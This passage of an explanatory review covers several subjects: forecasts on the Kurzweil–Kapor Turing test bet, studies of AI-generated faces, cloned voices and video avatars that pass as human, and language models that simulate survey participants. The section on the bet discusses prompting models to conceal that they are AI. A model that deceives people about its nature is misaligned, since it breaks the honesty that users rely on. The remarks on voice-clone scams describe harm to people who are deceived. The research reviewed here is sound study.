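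### What forecasters expect

Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. By the end of October 2025, 525 users had made forecasts, and the community prediction was an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win. In a separate question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), users forecast a date. In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the human foils do their best to show that they are people.

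Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have been less confident about the bet. Manifold's *AGI When?* listed the price at 58% in April 2025, and its *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed it at 52% in November 2025. By June 2026 the market had 985 traders and a price of 54%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

| Date | Metaculus, Kurzweil wins | Metaculus, median date for the long test | Manifold, AI passes the bet's test |
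|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | 4 December 2028 | |
| April 2025 | | | 58% |
| September 2025 | 85% | 11 April 2029 | |
| October 2025 | 85% | 10 May 2029 | |
| November 2025 | | | 52% |
| June 2026 | | | 54% |

The median forecast date for the long test moved back five months over about eight months. Some delay is normal, because every month without a pass rules out some of the earliest dates. But the date did not move forward even though Jones and Bergen published the GPT-4.5 result during this period. Forecasters apparently saw little connection between five-minute conversations with students and a long test with informed judges.

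The forecasts on the two Metaculus questions don't match well. In October 2025, the date forecast had a median in May 2029 and an upper quartile in October 2033, which implied a 50% to 75% chance that an AI would pass a long test before 2030, lower than the 85% for the bet. The bet's test may be easier, since its rules don't require judges who know about AI. The difference may also come from who made the forecasts, since three times as many people answered the question about the bet.

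Since then, Metaculus users have brought forward their dates for more general milestones. In June 2026 their median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was 23 June 2028, and by October it was 3 September 2027. They expected the first general AI system, which would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test among other conditions, in November 2030. The 85% forecast for the bet is a year old and may have risen as these dates moved earlier.

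### How a platform and a market produce a number

On a yes-or-no question, each Metaculus user enters a probability, and the community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five users forecast on the same day and enter 60%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 99%. The median is 85% and the mean is about 82%. If the most sceptical user drops from 60% to 10%, the mean falls to about 72%, but the median stays at 85%. One extreme forecast therefore has little influence. On a date question, users spread their probability over many dates. Metaculus combines these spreads, and the median is the date by which the combined probability reaches 50%.

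In a prediction market, a share in "AI passes the bet's test" pays 100 if yes and nothing if no, so a price of 54 corresponds to a probability of about 54%. Someone who thinks the true chance is 70% can expect to profit by buying, and each purchase raises the price. Traders who are more confident can stake more and move the price further, which improves the forecast if they are also better informed.

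A market's price can stay several points away from what informed traders believe, because traders must wait years to be paid. In June 2026, a trader who put the chance at 60% could buy at 54 and expect 60 back at the start of 2030. That is a gain of 11% over three and a half years, or about 3% a year, and the trader might do better elsewhere. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls this a classic problem with long-term markets, since correcting a price isn't worth locking up money for ten years.

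The headline year on Manifold's market for when an AI will pass a high-quality Turing test can be misleading. It is a mean, with every year after 2048 counted as 2049, so a modest chance of a very late date makes it much later. In 2025, when the headline year was 2031, one trader added up the yearly probabilities and found a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. The headline year moved to 2036 by March 2026 and to 2046 by May.

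That last figure is hard to reconcile with the market on the bet. A pass under the bet's rules should count in both markets. If there is a 54% chance of a pass by 2029, the mean can't be later than 2038, even if all the remaining probability falls on 2049. Traders could have profited from the contradiction, but might have had to wait decades to collect.

### Why a capable machine might not win the bet

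For a machine to pass the test, someone has to enter one that hides that it is an AI. Developers usually train commercial assistants to disclose that they are AI, and one Manifold trader argued that nobody would train a system to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. But special training may not be necessary. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". LLaMA's developer has also released its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can adapt it. Fooling a determined judge for two hours is harder, however, and answers that come too quickly or show too much knowledge might expose the model. A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, pointed out that people may still find ways to recognise an AI long after it has transformed the economy.

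The test also has to take place, and some traders doubted that anyone was planning one. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil can call for earlier ones if he finds the money. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, does not have to run more than two of these. Early sessions favour Kurzweil, because he wins if a machine passes just once. Either man could concede without a test.

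Finally, the committee has to rule on a session of at least three trials, but the published conditions apply to a single trial, and the rules do not specify how to combine the results. The perfect imitator described earlier, with a 56% chance in each trial, would have a 92% chance of passing a three-trial session if one successful trial is enough, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three.

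The smaller Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It resolves in Kurzweil's favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so a machine that could have passed but never took the test would not count.

The chance that Kurzweil wins by a test is therefore a product of several probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous condition has been met. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates:

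0.9 (a capable machine exists) × 0.8 (someone enters it in a test) × 0.85 (the committee rules that it passed) = 0.61

Multiplying three fairly high probabilities can give a result not far above even odds. To reach the 85% on Metaculus, each would have to be about 95%. A trader could be certain that a capable machine will exist and still reach Manifold's 54% by giving a 75% chance that someone enters it and a 72% chance that the committee passes it. So the gap between the two sites' forecasts may have little to do with how good their users expect AI to be.

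## Artificial voices, faces and video

Turing's game and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet both use typed text, so a machine can succeed at either without a voice or face. Researchers have tested artificial voices and faces mostly in recordings, which are easier to make convincing than a live call. By 2022, people could no longer tell generated photographs of faces from real ones. The first claim that a machine had passed as a person on live video came in October 2026, from the company that built the machine.

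### Photographs

Nightingale and Farid reported in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022) that people performed at chance at telling generated head shots from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid cite a second study with the same outcome in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025).

The synthetic faces in such studies typically come from generative adversarial networks. As *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains, one network produces images, a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first learns to produce more realistic faces. Training is therefore a kind of indistinguishability test judged by a program.

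People label some generated faces as human more often than photographs of actual humans, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. One proposed explanation is that generated faces look more average and familiar, and that people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person. Like GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, this result means that the fakes differ from the real thing in a way that misleads the judges.

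These results apply to selected images. Researchers usually remove pictures with obvious errors first, reasoning that a forger would do the same. The early studies also used faces of people who don't exist, so viewers had nobody to compare them with. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, extended the finding to faces that viewers knew.

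### Cloned voices

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that copies a particular speaker. It can succeed by sounding human or by sounding like that speaker. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested these separately, using clones of 220 American speakers made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs.

In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of real recordings of one speaker, 83% of pairs of a real speaker and their clone, and 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. In the naturalness test, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

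The clones were therefore better at sounding like the speaker than at sounding human. A clone can copy the pitch and accent that identify someone but still have an odd rhythm, which a listener may notice only when asked to listen for a fake. A scammer who imitates a relative on the phone mainly needs the voice to sound like that relative, because the victim is unlikely to be wondering whether it is synthetic.

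*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices, which don't copy anybody. Each of its three experiments had 50 listeners in the United Kingdom, who heard one sentence from each voice. The table shows how often listeners judged each kind of voice to be human.

| Experiment | Real people | Clones | Generic AI voices |
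|---|---|---|---|
| People and generic voices | 81% | | 41% |
| People and clones | 62% | 58% | |
| All three together | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Lavan and colleagues measured how well listeners could separate the voices with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of human voices that a listener calls human, F is the share of AI voices that the listener calls human, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the two shares are equal, d′ is zero and the listener can't tell the voices apart. A tendency to call voices human raises both shares, so it doesn't count as skill. In the experiment with people and clones, listeners called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones human. These shares convert to 0.31 and 0.20, and the difference gives a d′ of about 0.1. The listeners' average d′ was also 0.10, not significantly different from zero.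 In the first experiment, the average for generic voices was 1.30.

When all three kinds of voice appeared together, the average d′ for clones was 0.13, barely above zero but statistically significant. The paper gives 2.93 for generic voices in that experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% and 39% in the table, since those imply a d′ of about 0.9. Both figures indicate that listeners could recognise the generic voices.

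The human recordings were the same in all three experiments, but their score fell from 81% to 62% when the artificial voices in the test were clones instead of generic voices. Lavan and colleagues suggest that listeners began to second-guess themselves. A machine's score in such a test therefore depends partly on what else the judges hear.

Barrington and colleagues' percentages imply a d′ of about 0.7, much higher than the 0.1 for clones in Lavan and colleagues' test, although both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning. The recordings probably explain some of the gap. Lavan and colleagues used only sentences read aloud, regenerated any clip with obvious faults, and removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the human and artificial voices. This made the comparison fair, but it also took away some of the evidence that a speaker was human. Barrington and colleagues included unscripted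 speech. The six clips that all their listeners classified correctly were real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks and "ums".

Longer clips and unscripted speech made the naturalness task easier. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who doubts a caller should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions.

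They also predicted, without giving a date, that AI voices would "soon be indistinguishable from real ones". When they published this in March 2025, it was already true for short, cleaned-up sentences, according to data Lavan and colleagues had collected the previous October.

AI speech can differ from human speech even when listeners can't hear the difference. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training did not help listeners identify AI speech, but that their brains began to respond differently to it.

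### Recorded video

Results for recorded video are mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking. They also cite a large study by Groh and colleagues (2024) that used political speeches, in which accuracy was at least 80%. Viewers already knew how the politicians looked and spoke, so the fakes had to pass as those particular people. Accuracy was lower when participants only heard the speeches, so the picture gave viewers extra evidence.

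### Spoken conversation

In conversation, a machine must also choose words and a delivery that suit what the other person has just said. *Human or Machine?* recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine speech-to-speech systems in a studio, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Some prompts gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a bad exam result, and some also told it to sound human. By September 2025, 397 people playing an online game had made 2,968 judgements of whether the second speaker in a recording was a person or a machine.

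The table shows how often they answered "human". The last two systems are text-to-speech programs, which read out a script and don't have to hold a conversation.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
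| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | | 14% |
| Nari (reads a script) | 38% | |
| Spark-TTS (reads a script) | 26% | 37% |

Each conversational system's percentage is based on only about 60 judgements, so the ranking is unreliable, but the gap between the systems and real people is far too large to be due to chance. Systems that read scripted dialogue, either based on real conversations or written to sound like them, scored higher than most of the systems that had to respond on the spot, so the quality of the synthetic voice can't fully explain the gap.

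Annotators rated the conversations on 18 features to find out what distinguished the machines from people. The systems came close to people in logic, memory and pronunciation but did worse on delivery. Their rhythm was regular and their intonation flat, they put little stress on important words, and they used few breath sounds or fillers such as "um". Their tone often didn't fit the emotion in the words. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip around Korea, for example, a typical system might call it an amazing and fantastic choice.

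This diagnosis is less certain than the pass rates. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. Their knowledge may have influenced which features were rated as machine-like.

The test also left out much of what makes live conversation difficult. Many systems couldn't handle interruptions, so the researchers discarded many human conversations that contained them. They also evened out the pauses in all the recordings and removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI. These choices helped the systems, but they still failed. Nobody knows how much worse they would have done if their pauses had been left unchanged or if the judges could have questioned them.

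A program that the researchers trained on the ratings classified 96% of the test recordings correctly, and human listeners 73%. On the script readers, the program scored 93% and people scored 64%. Under the statistical part of the definition of behavioural realism, these voices were even further from human than the listeners' judgments suggest.

The nine systems date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. In June 2026, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, tested how GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni deal with vocal delivery. It didn't measure whether listeners take these systems for people. Liberman (2026) drew attention to the paper in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*.

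### Live video

In October 2026, the American start-up Tavus called its avatar model Griffin the "first model to pass the video Turing test", according to Business Today's *Beyond chatbots*. After a one-minute video call with a version called Griffin-Lite, 26 of 54 participants (48%) thought they had talked to a real person. Tavus' previous system had convinced one of 41 in a similar test, according to Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026).

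Tavus attributes the difference to a new design. In earlier avatars, one program transcribed the user's speech, then a language model wrote a reply, and then a third program voiced it, so the avatar had to wait for the user to finish. In Griffin, one component follows the user's voice and image, even while the avatar is talking, and decides more than once a second how to react. Another component generates the sound and picture. The avatar can nod or murmur "mm-hm" while the user is speaking, and it can treat a silence as time to think instead of the end of a turn.

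Both samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from one in 41 to 26 in 54 (48%). The right comparison for the 48% is the share of real callers that participants would have accepted as human, which was probably close to 100%, though Mediasat mentions no control group of real callers. The 50% benchmark is for three-party tests, but Tavus' participants met only one partner, and about half concluded it was a machine even though they had been told beforehand that it would be human.

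The participants also had little reason to test their partner. More than half said it had never occurred to them that their partner might not be human, and those who became suspicious usually did so within 20 seconds. By contrast, the 34 participants in *AI or Human?* (2025) knew they were taking part in a Turing test, in which they talked to a robot and judged whether an AI or a human operator was controlling it. Griffin's 48% shows that the avatar can go unnoticed in a short call by about half of the people who expect a human, but not how it would do against a judge who is trying to expose it.

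The chip-maker Nvidia separately tested the avatar Griffin-Lite. The avatar scored 3.83 out of 5 for audiovisual behaviour, where people scored 3.92, and 3.73 for perception, where people scored 4.20. A language model assigned these scores, so they are weak evidence of how human judges would rate the avatar. In *Human or Machine?*, nine off-the-shelf AI models averaged 45% accuracy at telling people from machines.

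### Why recordings pass first

Someone making a recording can discard failed attempts, but a live system has to use its first. Lavan and colleagues regenerated faulty clips before anyone heard them, and a forger can do the same.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose that each turn in a conversation has a probability p of containing a mistake that gives the machine away, and that mistakes occur independently. The chance of getting through n turns is then

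(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate p is 2% per turn, the machine passes a single turn 98% of the time but a 50-turn conversation only 36% of the time. To pass the full conversation 98% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.04%, or one-fiftieth as high. If developers halved the error rate every year, that would take between five and six years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a single clip could pass years before a long conversation does, even with steady progress.

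The evidence for this accumulation is mixed. Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better with longer clips, but *Human or Machine?* found no significant trend in accuracy with length. People who suspected Griffin early may have been reacting to something present throughout the call, such as the look of the face, rather than to an occasional mistake. If so, extra time would add little.

A live judge can also choose what to test. Someone on a video call can interrupt, or ask the other person to whisper or pass a hand in front of their face, whereas a recording contains only what its maker put there. An artificial caller therefore has to handle requests that its developers may not have foreseen.

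A live system has very little time to reply. *Human or Machine?* put gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns in its scripted dialogues to make them sound natural. Griffin-Lite takes an average of 430 milliseconds just to turn incoming audio into video. To reply as quickly as a person, it has to start before the other speaker has finished, which means predicting when they will stop.

### Whether the results form a trend

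The studies of recorded voices look most like a series. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier detection studies by Müller, Mai, Warren and their colleagues. The table lists these with the two studies from 2025, whose figures are averages of accuracy on real and cloned voices.

| Study | Year | Listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 2022 | 80% |
| Mai and colleagues | 2023 | 70% |
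| Warren and colleagues | 2024 | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 2025 | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, people and clones | 2025 | 52% |

The trend in these points is too unreliable for forecasting, although a straight line through them falls by almost seven percentage points a year and reaches 50% in 2026. The two studies from 2025 differ by 12 percentage points, nearly two years' worth of that decline, even though they used the same company's cloning service. Mai and colleagues used one English and one Chinese speaker, while Müller and colleagues used 107 speakers. The three earlier studies also didn't use the best commercial voices of their time, so while a decline is plausible, its rate partly reflects which software the researchers chose and can't be read as a measurement of technical progress.

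Results for faces, voices and live calls can't be joined into one curve because the tests differ in materials and scoring. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* also reports that people have no single skill for spotting both fake faces and fake voices. Tavus' two tests are the closest to a repeated measurement of live video, but two results can't show whether a trend is linear, exponential or logistic.

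A usable series would need the same procedure every year, with real people included as a baseline. *Human or Machine?* describes an online game designed to be repeated in this way. Researchers would also have to allow for changes in the judges. Players who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least, so an unchanged system could score lower each year as the public got used to artificial voices.

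## Language models that stand in for survey and experiment participants

Social scientists and market researchers who use language models as simulated participants test a model by giving it the same questions or choices they gave a group of people and comparing the answers. A chatbot or synthetic voice, by contrast, passes its test when a judge mistakes it for a person. The model is statistically indistinguishable from the group if no analysis of the answers can tell them apart better than chance. A stricter test checks whether the model gives the same answers as one named person. Researchers call a model set up to answer as a particular person a digital twin.

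A model that meets this standard might still fail in conversation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI copies of personalities, points out that matching someone's recorded answers is a much narrower test than convincing a judge who can talk to the copy or who knows the original.

### The average and the spread

Suppose that 100 people and 100 simulated people rate a proposal from 1 to 5. The numbers are invented.

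| Rating | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.55 |

A pollster who needs only the average would be satisfied. The spread gives the simulation away, and the total variation distance (TVD) measures by how much:

TVD = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ is the share of simulated people who do. In the example, the TVD is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.30. A judge who knows both distributions and sees one answer, equally likely to come from either, can identify its source correctly at most (1 + TVD)/2 of the time. Here that is 65%, which the judge reaches by answering "machine" to every 3 and "person" to everything else.

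Telling real people from simulated ones becomes easy when a judge sees 20 answers from the same source. Among 20 real people, at least one gives a 1 or a 5 about 99% of the time, while the simulated people never do. A judge who looks only for those ratings will be right more than 99% of the time.

The best simulations do far better than this on single questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a TVD of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, both for its own system, which can run on a laptop, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By the same formula, an ideal judge who saw one answer would be right 53% of the time. But this measure compares answers one question at a time, so it can't show whether a simulated person's answers fit together as a real person's do.

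### Agents built from interviews

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson, 2024) was an early comparison of chatbots and people in economic games. In the ultimatum game, a standard economic game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. According to a short review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), language models tend to reject low offers, as people do, but how closely they match people varies with the model and the prompt.

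In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulated counterparts answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and completed a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments. The participants repeated these tasks two weeks later.

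The second round was needed because people don't always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore reported normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = agent's match with the person / person's match with themselves two weeks later

On the survey, the agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own, a ratio of 0.85. For example, if a participant repeats 144 of her 177 answers and her agent matches 122, the ratio is 122/144, or 0.85.

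The correction is reasonable, since no agent could predict answers that a person changes at random. But the agents got 69% of answers correct, and the normalised result is easy to misread as 85%. Even random answers would match 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of about 0.33. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, and the two-hour interview added 0.14 to that.

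Some of the questions are about facts that are likely to come up in an interview. GPT-4o agents were right 99% of the time about whether participants were born in the United States, but only 47% of the time about whether those participants thought most people can be trusted.

In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, and tried also giving the model each participant's answers to other survey questions. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on the participants' own data. The last column divides each accuracy by 79.5%, the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

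| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 |

The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

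Interviews didn't help in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with an interview missed a participant's choice by 0.28 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone does just as well. When participants chose a second time, their choices differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

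### Digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on less familiar topics. To create the twins, they gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers from a public dataset of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared people and twins on 164 outcomes.

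The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly, and 0 would mean they captured none of them.

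| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Compared with 14 demographic facts, the 500 answers did not significantly change accuracy, but they did improve the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built on demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

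A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins weren't much better at group averages, which they missed by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would give a similarly accurate average.

Other studies report much higher correlations, but they correlate different things.

| Study | What the correlation covers | Correlation |
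|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One outcome, across people | 0.20 |
| Park and colleagues, 2024 | One person, across five economic games | 0.66 |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-4o agents | One economic game, across people | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* | 139 pairs of questionnaire measures, simulated against real | 0.70 to 0.73 |

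A model can score well across games by predicting that most people choose higher amounts in one game than in another. Scoring well across people requires predicting who is more generous than whom, which the GPT-4o agents barely did. Lee's figure concerns whether people who score high on one questionnaire also score high on another. The models mostly predicted the direction of these relationships correctly but were less reliable in predicting their strength.

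The two teams disagree about how much detailed personal data helps. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins with an interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. But Peng and colleagues found that twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. The most likely reason is that the studies used different tasks. The General Social Survey covers backgrounds and opinions that people also discuss in interviews, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies put people in situations that their earlier answers didn't cover. Park and colleagues' results for the economic games fit this explanation.

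### Centaur

Researchers can train a model on what people did, instead of describing a person in a prompt. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled Psych-101, a dataset that records in text about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points it gave. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur.

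Each model's score is its average negative log-likelihood. If the model gives probability p to what the person then does, the score for that choice is −ln p, so a lower average is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 on participants it hadn't been trained on, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, for the choice the person made. The other scores in the table are converted the same way. The specialist models are psychologists' existing models of particular tasks.

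| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | |

The logic result is less impressive than the others. Its questions were based on an American law school admission test that offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept all five, giving each a 20% probability would have done about as well as Centaur. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) also reports good predictions on six more experiments outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

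In these tests, Centaur saw a real person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also had it complete tasks using its own earlier choices as the history. In a two-slot-machine task, its runs earned an average of 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89) and people earned 52.8 (2.90), so the spread was almost identical. In another task, Centaur's runs showed the same range of strategies as people, some of whom repeat whatever was rewarded last time, while others plan ahead or mix the two. However, both tasks were in its training data.

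Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of normal human performance. It could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Science). A single memory test would therefore distinguish it from a person. The cause may be common to language models. Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the models' superhuman ability to predict text partly to short-term and long-term memory stronger than a person's, and call for different architectures and training.

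Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialist models in all four tasks. In two of the tasks, it beat those models even when given only the list of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. They had picked the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. Its predictions were significantly better with the true instructions, so it didn't ignore the instructions entirely.

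*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on whether Centaur behaves like a person. The memory and instruction tests are relevant to that question because they describe conditions in which Centaur behaves differently from a person.

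### Recurring failures

Simulated people's answers usually vary less than real people's. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the digital twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans'. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the spread of the simulated answers was 70% of the humans' when the model had only demographics, and 87% when it had both interviews and survey answers.

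Low spread also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often measure an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so halving the spread doubles the measured effect even if the difference is right. When given interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9 across the five experiments, and reduced spread explained a little over a third of the excess. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who used such a simulation to plan a study might recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed.

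It is also less certain than it first appeared that simulated participants reproduce which effects are larger. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effect sizes. The revision corrects one experiment's listed effect from 9.45, far above the others, to 0.41, which lowers the correlation for the same GPT-4o agents to 0.68. Opus 5.5 reaches 0.91 with interviews, but both estimates are based on only five experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not consistently match their size.

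Models also exaggerate how typical people are of their groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn that models used in place of participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups". Given someone's politics, a model tends to produce the matching opinion on every subject. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 for simulations that used interviews and survey answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

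A change of wording can alter results in ways that it wouldn't with people. People tend to keep a preselected option. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the first. Twins also did worse when different participants saw different versions of a question. For example, a pricing experiment may assign prices at random, but a model might treat a high price as evidence of a better product.

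Finally, simulated people are often too knowledgeable and rational. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request indicates how many steps ahead a player has thought. Nearly all the advanced methods in the study failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests. Richer personal data may not solve this problem, since it reduced seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured but had no measurable effect on excess rationality in the games.

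### Whether newer models are closer to people

Park and colleagues' revised study is the newest comparison of an older and a newer model on the same people. Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, but it was less humanlike in other respects.

| Agents with interviews | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of survey answers, relative to people | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
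| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1 |

Opus 5.5's gain in accuracy over GPT-4o may only reflect more consistent answers. When the researchers ran GPT-4o twice, it repeated 79% of its answers, close to the 81% that the human participants repeated after two weeks. Opus 5.5 was far more consistent than people. After a statistical correction for inconsistency, the two models were equally accurate on the survey.

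Other results show no steady improvement either. Peng and colleagues tested Centaur and the then-new GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. In Lee's comparison of three Llama releases, the newest did worst on two of three main measures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models, from a small one to a frontier model, on two large surveys. None of them, not even the most capable, predicted individuals better than the strongest conventional statistical baseline. In the European study, Opus 5.5 matched the distribution of answers on new questions more closely than Opus 5 did (a TVD of 0.033 against 0.037), but it was right less often about the direction of differences between groups (81% against 83%).

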